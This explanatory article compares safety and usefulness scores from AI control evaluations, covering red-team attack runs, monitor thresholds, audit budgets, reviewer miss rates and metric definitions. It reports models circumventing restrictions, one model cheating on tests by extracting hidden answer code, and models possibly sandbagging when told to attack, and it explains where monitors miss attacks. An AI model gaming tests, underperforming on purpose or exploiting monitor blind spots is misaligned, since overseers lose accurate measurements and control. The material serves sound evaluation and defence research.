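# Comparing safety–usefulness results from different AI control evaluations

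## What a safety–usefulness result records

An AI control evaluation tests whether safeguards prevent an AI from causing harm even if it tries to. The concern is that training may produce a model whose aims differ from its developer's, and that a capable model may hide the difference. Developers who cannot rule this out can still ask how much harm the model could do if it tried. The evaluation's result is a pair of numbers, both usually between 0 and 1. Safety is how often the safeguards prevent harm when the model tries to cause it, and usefulness is how much legitimate work gets done with the safeguards in place. Research groups obtain these numbers with different models, software environments and amounts of human review, so it is often unclear whether a safety of 0.8 from one group is better than 0.7 from another, or whether the two can be compared at all.

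### Two teams and two sets of runs

The test is a game. *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a version in which a blue team sets up safeguards and a red team builds a model that tries to get past them. The safeguards together form the control measure, which might be automated monitoring, human approval for consequential steps, or both. The capable AI that does the work is the untrusted model, and the red team decides how it behaves when it attacks. The blue team may also use a trusted model, usually a weaker one, which everyone assumes is not hostile.

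The game takes place in a setting, which consists of an environment and its tasks, forbidden outcomes and scoring rules. UK AISI's *Introducing ControlArena*, which announces a software library for such experiments, gives the example of an AI assistant that maintains cloud configurations. The main task is to update a configuration, and the side task is to weaken its security while doing so. The red team may explicitly instruct the model to attempt the side task.

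People can stand in for a hostile AI because they have advantages that it would lack. *Control Evaluations*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), lists more time to plan, complete information about the safeguards, and the chance to learn from failed attempts, whereas a hostile AI would probably be shut down after its first. Safeguards that hold against people should therefore hold against the model. This inference weakens as models improve, and CeSIA expects it to fail once models can devise attacks that people could not understand even with ample time.

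Usefulness and safety are measured on separate runs. Suppose the blue team has the model work honestly on 200 tasks, and the model completes 170 of them under the safeguards. Usefulness is 170/200 = 0.85. The red team has the model attack in another 100 runs, and the safeguards stop 80 of the attacks. Safety is 80/100 = 0.80.

Evaluators measure safety on attack runs and usefulness on honest runs because a hostile model that wanted to escape notice would attack rarely and otherwise do its job. If it attacked in 1 task out of 1,000, 99.9% of tasks would be free of harm even with safeguards that stopped nothing, so a safety score averaged over all tasks would barely measure how well the safeguards work. The other 999 tasks make up nearly all the work, and honest runs are a fair sample of them. Honest runs are also needed to detect when a control measure discards useful work, since one that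 rejected every output would still score a safety of 1.00.

*Evaluating Red Team and Blue Team Capability for AI Control Research*, a 2026 proposal for rating both teams, follows this pattern with 60 honest runs and 60 attack runs. It sets the monitor's alarm threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of the honest runs (three runs), then uses the attack runs to calculate the safety score at that threshold.

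Usefulness measured on honest runs is the work the developer gets from a well-behaved model, or from a hostile one that is waiting to attack. If an alarm turned out to be real, the developer would probably withdraw the model, retrain it and add restrictions, and neither the safety nor the usefulness figure includes the work lost in those months. This method also assumes that the harm is separate from the work, as when a coding assistant leaks data on the side. If a hostile model would instead sabotage the work itself, for example by handing in research that is subtly worse than it could have been, honest runs no longer measure what the developer would receive, and usefulness has to be measured on the attack runs as well.

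### Operating points and the frontier

A control measure usually has more than one pair of safety and usefulness values. The blue team can lower the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm, or have reviewers inspect more outputs, and each choice is an operating point with its own pair. CeSIA gives the example of raising the share of actions that people audit from 0.1% to 1%, which may add little safety and cost a lot. The table shows four invented operating points for one control measure.

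| Operating point | Honest tasks completed (of 200) | Usefulness | Attacks stopped (of 100) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 190 | 0.95 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Q | 170 | 0.85 | 80 | 0.80 |
| R | 140 | 0.70 | 75 | 0.75 |
| S | 120 | 0.60 | 95 | 0.95 |

With usefulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, better points lie further up and to the right:

```
Safety
0.95 |--------S
0.90 |        |
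0.85 |        |
0.80 |        +-------------------Q
0.75 |                R           |
0.70 |              (dominated)   |
0.65 |                            |
0.60 |                            +-------P
0.55 |                                    |
     +--------+-------+-------+-------+-------+
     0.5     0.6     0.7     0.8     0.9     1.0  Usefulness
```

Q dominates R because it is higher on both axes (0.85 against 0.70 and 0.80 against 0.75), although dominance requires only that a point be at least as good on both axes and better on one. Someone who cares only about safety and usefulness has no reason to choose R. P, Q and S form the frontier because no other available point equals or beats any of them on both axes. Moving from P to Q lowers usefulness by 0.10 and raises safety by 0.20, while moving from Q to S lowers usefulness by 0.25 and raises safety by 0.15. The data don't show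 whether either trade is worth making. The frontier is drawn in steps because the team tested nothing between the points, and a sloped line would imply results that no one has measured.

Suppose a rival control measure yields a single point, T, with usefulness 0.90 and safety 0.70. T lies outside the steps, so none of the four points dominates it, but it dominates none of them either. The two measures therefore remain unranked, even though the numbers are exact and come from the same setting. Other fields face the same difficulty. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020), a methodological review, extends dominance to whole sets: one set dominates another if each point of the other is dominated by some point in it. It warns that even a looser relation, under which one set only has to be generally better, may leave many pairs of sets incomparable.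 To choose between the measures, an evaluator has to decide how much usefulness a given gain in safety is worth, which is a judgement about the deployment.

Almost any setting has two extreme operating points. Using the untrusted model without safeguards normally gives the most usefulness and the least safety. Using the trusted model for every task gives perfect safety, by assumption, but only as much usefulness as a weaker model can provide. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda, therefore calls for main tasks on which frontier models are reasonably competent and weaker models do much worse. If the weak model did nearly as well, the best control measure would be to use it for everything, and the evaluation would provide little information about safeguards for the strong model.

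### Who wants a common metric

Researchers want to compare results so they can choose between methods and see whether the field is advancing. *Evaluating Red Team and Blue Team Capability* examines whether monitors are improving faster than attackers. It rates each side on a scale like the one used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. In its experiments, six models competed against one another, each as both monitor and attacker. After an automated researcher tuned the prompts on both sides, monitors gained about 16 rating points on attackers for each point of general capability, which improved their odds by roughly 10%. With plain prompts, monitors lost about 14 rating points for each point of capability. The post reports only low to medium confidence in these findings, and the error bars are wide. Its formula has a separate term for the environment because the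 same monitor can catch more attacks in one environment than in another.

*The changing north star of AI control*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who had spent three months improving a safety–usefulness trade-off, argues that frontiers are becoming a number that researchers can optimise and publish without making anyone much safer. The author would rather measure how long a bad model keeps acting before someone stops it. This objection concerns the choice of axes, so it would apply even if all results were perfectly comparable.

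Developers have a more immediate use for the numbers because they must decide whether a model may run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes one such decision. The company had paused internal use of a model after the model circumvented restrictions, and it then replayed a small set of the earlier cases with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and kept tuning the safeguards to reduce needless interruptions without weakening protection, which on the plot means moving right without moving down. The replay was not a full control evaluation because no red team directed the model, and OpenAI notes that a rerun may not repeat the original misbehaviour.

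Safeguards use resources that a count of completed tasks would not measure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of a new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored. A developer deciding on a deployment needs to know whether results from elsewhere would hold under its own workload, and what resources the safeguards would require.

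Outsiders (regulators, customers, journalists) mostly want to track progress and compare companies. That is hard because much of the testing stays inside the firms that build the models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. Public scoreboards for other kinds of safety show the demand. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) combines indicators from six domains into one score for each of nine developers, from 2.66 for Anthropic down to 0.33 for Mistral. In December, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks, partly to compare safety performance across models.

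Scale AI's *Fortress*, which tests whether language models refuse dangerous requests, comes closer to a control result because it reports two scores. It pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one to measure both risky answers and needless refusals. The leaderboard prints the refusal score in parentheses but ranks models by risk alone, so a model that refused everything would come first.

### Three claims of increasing strength

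People who compare control results may be making any of three claims, each requiring stronger evidence than the one before. The weakest is that A beats B in one setting. A stronger claim is that A beats B across settings, including untested settings of the same general kind. The strongest is that the settings share a scale, so that a score of 0.8 means the same in one as in another.

The invented safety scores below show how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Both control measures operate at a usefulness of 0.85 throughout, and a failed attack counts as a safe outcome.

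| Setting | No safeguards | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code maintenance | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Server administration | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Data analysis | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

A beats B in code maintenance and server administration but not in data analysis, so it is not the better measure in general. A scores 0.80 in both settings where it leads, but the two scores reflect different reductions in successful attacks. In code maintenance, 30 attacks in 100 succeed without safeguards and 20 succeed with A, so A stops a third of the attacks that would have worked. In server administration, A reduces the number from 90 to 20, stopping more than three quarters of them. Averaging A's scores would mix these different effects.

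The shared scale matters most to a reader who never sees A and B in the same setting. A reader who saw only A's result from data analysis (0.55) and B's from code maintenance (0.75) would conclude that B leads by 0.20. Compared within the same setting, B leads by 0.10 in data analysis, but A leads by 0.05 in code maintenance.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for comparing attack success rates, the shares of attacks that evaluators judge to have succeeded. Safety in a control evaluation is often one minus such a rate. A rate of 0.65 is larger than a rate of 0.40, but that comparison describes only the runs that took place. To draw conclusions about further runs, one has to treat the rates as estimates of some underlying quantity. To call one method superior, one must also show that this quantity captures what "superior"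 means. The paper gives the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. A larger sample would not fix this comparison, because the two figures estimate different things.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison is meaningful if the underlying quantities are comparable and the scores measure them validly. Within one setting, evaluators can largely meet the first condition by giving both control measures the same tasks, attacker, audit budget and scoring rules. Across settings, all of these can change at once, and any of them may cause a difference in scores. A different counting rule alone can change the safety score for the same runs. For example, the table above treats a failed attack as safe, whereas *Evaluating Red Team and Blue Team Capability* leaves out attacks that fail without being caught.

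## Checking that safety and usefulness are defined alike

Two reports can both describe safety as the share of attacks stopped and usefulness as the share of work completed, yet count different things. Before comparing their numbers, readers need to know what each measure counts, per what unit, and over which runs. The table lists some possible answers.

| | Safety | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Event counted | Forbidden actions, completed harms, or alarms | Tests passed, changes accepted, or hours and money spent |
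| Unit | Attempt, run, or sequence of tasks | Attempt, task, or success |
| Runs included | All attack runs, or only those in which the attack could have worked | Honest runs, attack runs, or only runs without cheating |

If two reports differ in any of these entries, readers can make the scores comparable by recalculating one under the other's definition, but only if the team has published how each run behind that score ended.

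### What counts as a safe run

Suppose a red team has the untrusted model try to leak a database in 100 attack runs, which end as follows (the figures are invented).

| How the run ended | Runs |
|---|---|
| The model never tried to open the database | 15 |
| It tried but made a mistake and failed, with no alarm | 25 |
| An alarm stopped the leak in time | 40 |
| The leak happened and the alarm came afterwards | 8 |
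| The leak happened with no alarm | 12 |

The leak did not happen in 80 of the 100 runs, which gives a safety of 0.80. If the team excludes the 40 runs in which the attack failed on its own, the safeguards stopped 40 of the remaining 60, and safety is 0.67. Safety is 0.48 if the team counts alarms instead, and 0.15 if it counts only the runs in which the model did not touch the database.

The 0.80 measures how often this model does no harm in this setting, but it credits the safeguards with attacks that failed because of the model's own mistakes. A more capable attacker would make fewer mistakes. If it made none and the safeguards still stopped two attacks in three, the score would fall from 0.80 to 0.67 even though the safeguards had not changed. The 0.48 includes eight alarms that came too late to prevent harm, and the 0.15 reflects the model more than the safeguards.

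Published benchmarks differ in similar ways. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies 40 benchmarks that test whether AI agents behave safely. Sixteen score single actions, such as whether the agent called a tool that an attacker wanted it to call. Ten score outcomes, such as whether the agent completed a harmful task. Another 11 measure patterns across many scenarios, and three measure latent tendencies. Only two of the 40 weight failures by severity. Without such weights, an unnecessary notification can count as much as a transfer of $10,000 to the wrong account.

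Twelve of the 40 use an attack success rate or a close variant as their main metric, but a shared name is weak evidence of a shared definition. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks and their metric definitions in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, and found that some used the same name for different measurements.

| Name | What it measures in different benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Safety score | Strict avoidance of leaks; safety for a particular user, with equal weights; medical safety, with unequal weights |
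| Attack success | All successful attacks; successes with repeats of a strategy removed; successes graded by severity |
| Refusal | Refusing harmful requests; refusing harmless requests; abstaining when uncertain |
| Accuracy | Correct moderation labels; correct short answers; obedience to explicit rules |

For refusal, even whether a higher rate is better depends on the requests, because a model should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Solanke has not counted how many metrics in the catalogue conflict like this, so the examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

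### Failures per attempt and per run

One attack run may contain many attempts, and a safety score depends on whether the team counts attempts or runs. In an invented example, 3% of attempts get past the safeguards under control measure C, and a run contains 10 attempts. Under measure D, only 1% get past, but a run contains 100. A run is safe if every attempt in it fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a run of n attempts is safe with probability (1 − p)^n.

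| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Safety per attempt | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Safety per run | 0.97^10 = 0.74 | 0.99^100 = 0.37 |
| Safety over 10 attempts | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Safety over 100 attempts | 0.05 | 0.37 |

D is safer per attempt, but C is safer per run. The ranking reverses only because D's runs include more attempts, since D is safer at any equal number of attempts. Whether to correct for this depends on why D's runs include more attempts. If D's setting merely has longer tasks, the fair comparison is at an equal number of attempts. If D allows more attempts because it never interrupts the model, the extra attempts are an effect of D and should count in its safety score.

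The right unit also depends on the harm. One leak of a model's weights may be as bad as ten, so a developer would want to know the chance of at least one leak. Small thefts add up, so the expected number per run is more informative for them. That number is 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 for C and 100 × 0.01 = 1 for D.

The formula can mislead because attempts within a run may not be independent. Suppose C's monitor always misses one trick, and the attacker finds it in 3 runs out of 100 and then uses it every time. The failure rate per attempt is still 3%, but 97 runs in 100 are safe however many attempts they contain. If reviewers instead withdraw the model the first time they catch it, and they catch every attempt that does not succeed, then the first attempt determines whether the run is safe. Safety per run is back to 0.97 for C and 0.99 for D.

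A team that has recorded the order and outcome of every attempt can calculate its score under any of these rules, but readers often have much less information. Of the 45 works that Li and colleagues compared (the 40 benchmarks and five related resources), 26 omitted the number of tasks, the number of tools, or both.

Control researchers calculate safety in more than one way. *Replication of AI Control Paper*, an unfinished personal project, compares the definitions in *AI Control* (Greenblatt and colleagues, 2024), a founding paper of the field, and the ControlArena library. It reports that *AI Control* defines safety as the chance that no code with a hidden flaw gets through in a whole sequence of problems, while ControlArena defines it as the share of attack runs in which the side task failed. The project's author was still checking this point.

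### Measures of useful work

Evaluators can measure usefulness as task success, time, money or reviewers' hours. Task success is the simplest measure, but it depends on who or what judges the work. In March, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared automated tests with human reviewers on the same code. The code came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent fixes a real software issue and automated tests check whether the fix works. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed 296 fixes by AI agents and said whether they would accept each one, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

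Maintainers vary in their judgements, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each agent's approval rate by 68%, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. On average, approval rates were 35 percentage points below the pass rates in the automated tests before this adjustment, and still 24 points below after it.

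A usefulness score based on tests would also show more progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 than one based on maintainers' decisions. Opus 4 passed the tests with 60 fixes and the older Sonnet with 51, but the share of fixes that maintainers would accept barely rose, because much of the improvement was code that worked but was badly written. METR does not treat the gap between the two measures as a limit on what agents can do, since the agents had only one attempt and could not respond to a review. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

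Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warned in July 2026 that tests from open-source projects may reject valid solutions because developers wrote them to check one particular change. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes repairs to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, some of whose tests had rejected valid work. After the repairs, accuracy generally rose, though it fell for the two weakest of the 19 agents, and some agents with close scores changed places in the ranking. If one team used the old tests and another used the repaired ones, the change in tests could explain a difference of a few points between two control measures.

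A pass/fail score also discards information that the test has collected. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) notes that the test measures the new running time but keeps only whether it is below a threshold. The paper also found that median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47 among leading agents with tied pass rates.

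Including cost in the measure of usefulness can separate agents with equal task success, and it can make a lower-scoring agent attractive. In a comparison in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), the most accurate agent cost $170.78. Another cost $34.16 and was 14.6 points less accurate, though 48 tasks were too few to confirm the difference. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) records accuracy and cost, and on average fewer than a third of the models it tests are on the accuracy–cost frontier.

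Cost per attempt and cost per success can rank agents differently. Suppose one agent spends $100 on 50 attempts and succeeds 20 times, while another spends $75 on 50 attempts and succeeds 10 times. The second costs less per attempt ($1.50 against $2.00) but more per success ($7.50 against $5.00). *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends reporting both figures in dollars, along with the prices used, because token counts (the amount of text a model processes) are not comparable across models. Its total cost includes the computing used to run the environment and verify the work. For a control measure, the total should also include monitoring and human review.

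Time matters most when an opportunity can disappear, as with a link that expires. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* proposes a score for such cases that does not depend on hardware speed. If the agent has R chances to act before the opportunity closes and acts correctly on chance r, it scores (R − r + 1)/R. Acting on the second of five chances scores 0.8, and missing all five scores 0. A control measure that holds each step for human approval might sharply lower task success in a test with deadlines but leave it unchanged in a test without them.

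Reviewers' hours are easy to overlook because the reviewers are not the people whose work gets done faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that reviewers have accepted into the product. By April 2026 each active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Each reviewer's load had also doubled, and spending on AI tools per pull request had risen more than tenfold since July 2025.

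People reviewed 89% of pull requests before the change and 68% at the end, and more of their reviews were approvals without a comment. Developers did not later reverse more changes relative to output, so He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The review load doubled in pull requests but probably grew less in hours, since approving without a comment takes less time than reading carefully. A control measure that relies on human review could therefore become more useful, as measured by completed tasks, while the review that keeps it safe becomes less thorough.

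### Runs in which the model cheats

Evaluators also have to decide how to treat runs in which the model breaks the rules of the test. METR (2026) showed how much can depend on that decision in June, when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model can keep running.

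GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
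| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The three estimates come from the same model and the same set of attempts, yet the largest is more than 20 times the smallest. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, so the interval in that row is very wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

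The effect of such a rule depends on how often each model cheats, so a reader cannot correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. All three rules give the same result for a model that never cheats. Changing the rule can therefore change how two models rank as well as their scores. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks influences how often a model cheats, so two teams using the same rule may still get different results from the same model.

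Teams running control evaluations have to decide how to count cheating when they measure usefulness. Suppose a model completes 150 of 200 honest tasks properly, cheats on 30 and fails 20. Its usefulness is 150/200 = 0.75 if cheating counts as failure, 150/170 = 0.88 if the team discards the tasks where it cheated, and 180/200 = 0.90 if cheating counts as success. The difference of 0.15 between the lowest and highest figures is larger than many of the differences between control measures in the examples so far.

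### Separate and joint scores

A pair of scores does not show whether the useful runs and the safe runs are the same runs. Suppose 80 of 100 runs are useful and 80 are safe. If the 20 useless runs are also the 20 unsafe ones, 80 runs are both useful and safe. If the two groups of failures do not overlap, 40 runs fail in one way or the other and only 60 are both. The joint share therefore lies between 60% and 80%. For a usefulness of u and a safety of s, the general limits are

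max(0, u + s − 1) ≤ joint share ≤ min(u, s).

Multiplying the two scores gives 64% in this example, which is correct only if the two kinds of failure are independent.

Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, report separate and joint scores for agents that write code. Code is functional if it passes its tests and secure if it withstands a known attack. The team compared several procedures for improving the software around the model, and two of them gave these results:

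| Changes accepted | Functional | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that reduce security violations | 70.0% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| Those that satisfy a fixed constraint | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

On the separate scores, the procedure in the top row is as functional as the other and more secure. On the joint score, it is 13.3 points worse because many of its secure solutions did not work. That difference is only four of the 30 tasks, so the result shows that the ranking can reverse but is weak evidence about which procedure is better.

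If a control evaluation measures usefulness on honest runs and safety on attack runs, no run has both scores, so the evaluation cannot report the share of runs that were both useful and safe. The limits above do not apply either. Multiplying a usefulness of 0.85 by a safety of 0.80 gives 0.68, but that is not the share of any set of runs.

Evaluators can calculate a joint share if they score both safety and usefulness on the attack runs, as they need to when a hostile model might sabotage the work itself. This is the share of attack runs in which the model finished its main task and caused no harm. A team could also run each task once honestly and once with an attack, then report the share of tasks on which both runs went well. That share would be comparable only with results from teams that paired their runs in the same way. Solanke describes a benchmark called NESSiE that pairs questions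 similarly. A model earns the joint score only if it withholds forbidden information in one case and provides authorised information in the matching case.

Comparing a joint score from one evaluation with a separate usefulness score from another would make the first evaluation look worse than it is. ST-WebAgentBench, one of the benchmarks Li and colleagues classified, has a joint score for completing web tasks within a set of policies. On average, this score is less than two-thirds of the ordinary completion rate.

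Most of the 40 benchmarks in that survey do not give separate safety and usefulness scores to compare. Twenty-four measure only safety, 12 report both separately, three combine them in a joint score, and one tests whether agents refuse legitimate requests. Six of the benchmarks concern autonomy and human control, the area closest to control evaluations, and five of those measure only safety.

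## Matching audit budgets, models and testing effort

Two teams can define safety and usefulness the same way and still get different scores for the same safeguards. One team may have more reviewers, a weaker attacker or less time to look for attacks. Any of these differences can change a safeguard's score by more than the gap between two safeguards, and some can reverse how the safeguards rank.

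### Safety at a fixed audit budget

The audit budget is the share of cases that trusted reviewers can inspect, where a case may be an action, an output or a whole run. Often a monitor gives each case a suspicion score and reviewers inspect the cases that score highest. Suppose for now that reviewers stop every attack they inspect and approve all honest work. Safety then equals the monitor's detection rate, the share of attacks it sends to review.

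The budget determines how suspicious a case must look before anyone inspects it. Let a be the base rate (the share of cases that are attacks), d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate (the share of honest cases that go to review). Attacks and honest cases together fill the budget b:

a·d + (1 − a)·f = b

When attacks are rare, a is close to 0 and the equation reduces to f ≈ b. Safety is therefore the detection rate at a false alarm rate roughly equal to the audit budget. For example, with 10 attacks among 10,000 cases and a budget of 1%, reviewers inspect 100 cases. At least 90 of those are honest, so the false alarm rate is between 90/9,990 = 0.90% and 100/9,990 = 1.00%.

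*Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) derives the same constraint for hospital alarms, since staff can respond to only so many patients. The paper points out that the constraint depends on the base rate, so detection and false alarm rates alone don't show whether a monitor fits a budget. This can distort control evaluations, because attacks may make up half of the test runs. If a team has 60 honest and 60 attack runs and reviewers inspect 5% of the total, they see six runs, and even a perfect monitor scores a safety of only 6/60 = 0.10. The proposal for rating red and blue teams avoids this by setting its threshold on the honest runs alone, which imitates a deployment where attacks are rare.

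Two invented monitors, M and N, show why the budgets have to match. Both give honest cases suspicion scores that follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Attack scores are also normally distributed, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for M, and a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 2 for N. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and let z be the value at which Φ(z) equals the audit budget b (z is −2.33 for a budget of 1%). M then detects a share Φ(2 + z) of attacks, and N detects Φ(1.2 + 0.5z).

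| Audit budget | Attacks M catches | Attacks N catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 51% |
| 2% | 48% | 57% |
| 5% | 64% | 65% |
| 10% | 76% | 71% |
| 20% | 88% | 78% |

The ranking flips where 2 + z = 1.2 + 0.5z, which gives z = −1.6 and a budget of about 5.5%. N does better below that budget because its wide spread makes some attacks look very suspicious. The same spread makes 12% of attacks look more innocent than the average honest case, and N would catch those only with a budget above 50%.

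A reader who had M's result at a 10% budget and N's at 1% would compare 76% with 51% and conclude that M is much better. With a 1% budget for both, N catches 14 more attacks in every 100 than M does. M also has the larger area under its curve, a common summary that covers all false alarm rates, including many that would produce more alarms than any review team could check. Makers of anti-virus software often use the detection rate at one stated false alarm rate instead, according to *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023).

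Published comparisons often leave false alarm rates unmatched. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models detect prompt injections, which are instructions that attackers plant in web pages to redirect an AI agent. On HTML pages, GPT-6 Astra flagged 14% of the harmless pages and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4%. Half of the test pages contained an injection, so the reported accuracy implies that Astra caught about 97% of injections and Opus 5.5 about 80%. These figures don't show which model would catch more if reviewers could inspect only 4% of pages. The team's own small detector caught about 98% of injections and flagged 1.4% of harmless pages. It beat both models on both measures, so the mismatch doesn't affect its comparison with them, but it had the advantage of being trained on pages from the same benchmark.

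Audit budgets, like safety scores, need to be in the same unit to be compared. If each run contains 100 actions and reviewers inspect 1% of honest actions, selecting each independently, they will inspect at least one action in about 63% of honest runs.

### Reviewers who miss attacks

Real reviewers approve some attacks. If they recognise a share r of the attacks they inspect, safety falls from d to r·d. With r = 0.8 and a budget of 10%, M's safety becomes 61% and N's 57%, so M still ranks higher. The order can change if reviewers do better with one monitor than with the other. Suppose only N explains its alarms, and the explanations raise its r to 0.9. N's safety is then 64%, higher than M's 61%, even though N flags fewer attacks at this budget.

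The value of r may also depend on how often reviewers encounter an attack. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, review experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a scanned bag. Miss rates have risen from 10% to 30–40% when experimenters only made the target rarer. People remain about as good at telling targets from other objects, but they require more evidence before they report one. In one experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%.

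If the same happened to people reviewing M's alarms at a budget of 10%, safety would be 0.76 × 0.93 = 71% in a test full of attacks and 0.76 × 0.70 = 53% in deployment. These numbers only illustrate how large the effect could be, because reading code is a different task from searching an image. Caruso and colleagues cite recent studies, on road hazards and on blood cells, in which rare targets made people more cautious only if they received feedback on their accuracy. Reviewers in a deployment may seldom learn that they missed something, so the effect could be smaller for them than for participants in a test with feedback.

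How rare attacks seem to reviewers depends on the share of attacks among the cases they inspect, which falls as the budget grows. With 10 attacks in 10,000 cases and a budget of 1%, M selects 100 cases for review, of which about four (4%) are attacks. At 10%, it selects 1,000, of which about eight (0.8%) are attacks. A larger budget therefore sends more attacks to reviewers, but if rarity lowers their attention, each attack becomes harder to notice. Both shares are far below what some professionals accept. Ratigan and colleagues cite a survey of critical care physicians in South Korea, whose median respondent wanted at least 28.5% of alarms to be genuine.

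### Usefulness relative to the two models

Even with equal budgets, usefulness depends on how capable the models are. Suppose two teams report the following shares of tasks completed.

| Setting | Trusted model alone | With safeguards | Untrusted model, unrestricted | Rescaled usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 40% | 70% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Report writing | 70% | 76% | 80% | 0.60 |

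The last column places the result with safeguards between the two extremes:

rescaled usefulness = (with safeguards − trusted alone) / (unrestricted − trusted alone)

A rescaled usefulness of 0 means that the team could have completed as much work with the trusted model alone, and 1 means that the safeguards did not reduce the number of tasks completed. Report writing has higher raw usefulness than software repair (76% against 70%) but lower rescaled usefulness (0.60 against 0.75).

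The raw figure better shows how much work gets done. The rescaled figure is closer to what a developer needs when deciding whether to run the untrusted model, because the trusted model is the safe alternative. By accepting some risk, the developer gains 30 points over the trusted model in software repair, but only 6 in report writing.

Within one setting, rescaling never changes the order of control measures that use the same two models, because it subtracts the same number from each score and divides by the same positive number. The order can change if the measures use different trusted models. If the software repair team had used a trusted model that completed 60% of tasks alone, and the result with safeguards had still been 70%, rescaled usefulness would have been 0.50 instead of 0.75. Teams should therefore publish all three percentages, so that readers can see whether the trusted or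 the untrusted model's score changed the scale.

Researchers already use this ratio in work on weak-to-strong generalisation, where a strong model learns from labels that a weaker model produced. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) calls it the "performance gap recovered" and credits it to Burns and colleagues (2023). When the two extremes are close, small differences in accuracy produce large differences in the ratio. In one set of experiments in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model's accuracy was 11.4% and the strong model's ceiling was 19.6%. Two training settings with accuracies of 19.6% and 17.6% had ratios of 100% and 76%, so a difference of two points became one of 24. The best setting reached 21.8%, a ratio of 127%. Rescaled usefulness could also exceed 1 if reviewers corrected the untrusted model's mistakes while checking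 its work.

Errors grow in the same proportion. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009, but the gap between its two models is only about 0.21, so the ratio is 0.421 ± 0.042. In the invented example, a two-point error in the middle column changes the software repair ratio by 0.05 and the report writing ratio by 0.20. The report writing ratio could then be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.80, too wide a range to rank report writing below software repair. Errors in the two extremes widen the range further, and if the models perform equally well the ratio is undefined. These errors are another reason to prefer a setting where the trusted model does much worse than the untrusted one.

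### Attackers and judges

Measured safety depends on the attacker's skill, and teams disagree about how much skill to assume. UK AISI notes that earlier research looked for control measures that could withstand the best attacks people knew of. It argues that near-term models are unlikely to attack that well, so developers can use what they know about a model's limits to design cheaper safeguards. Both approaches are reasonable, but a safety score of 0.90 against attacks a model can devise itself is not better evidence of safety than 0.70 against attacks designed by experts.

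Naming the model doesn't fully specify the attacker. A model might deliberately underperform when the red team asks it to attack. Training it on attacks could fix this, but could also teach it skills it never had. Because of this problem, which UK AISI lists as open, two red teams using the same model may end up with different attackers, so they need to report how they prompted or trained it.

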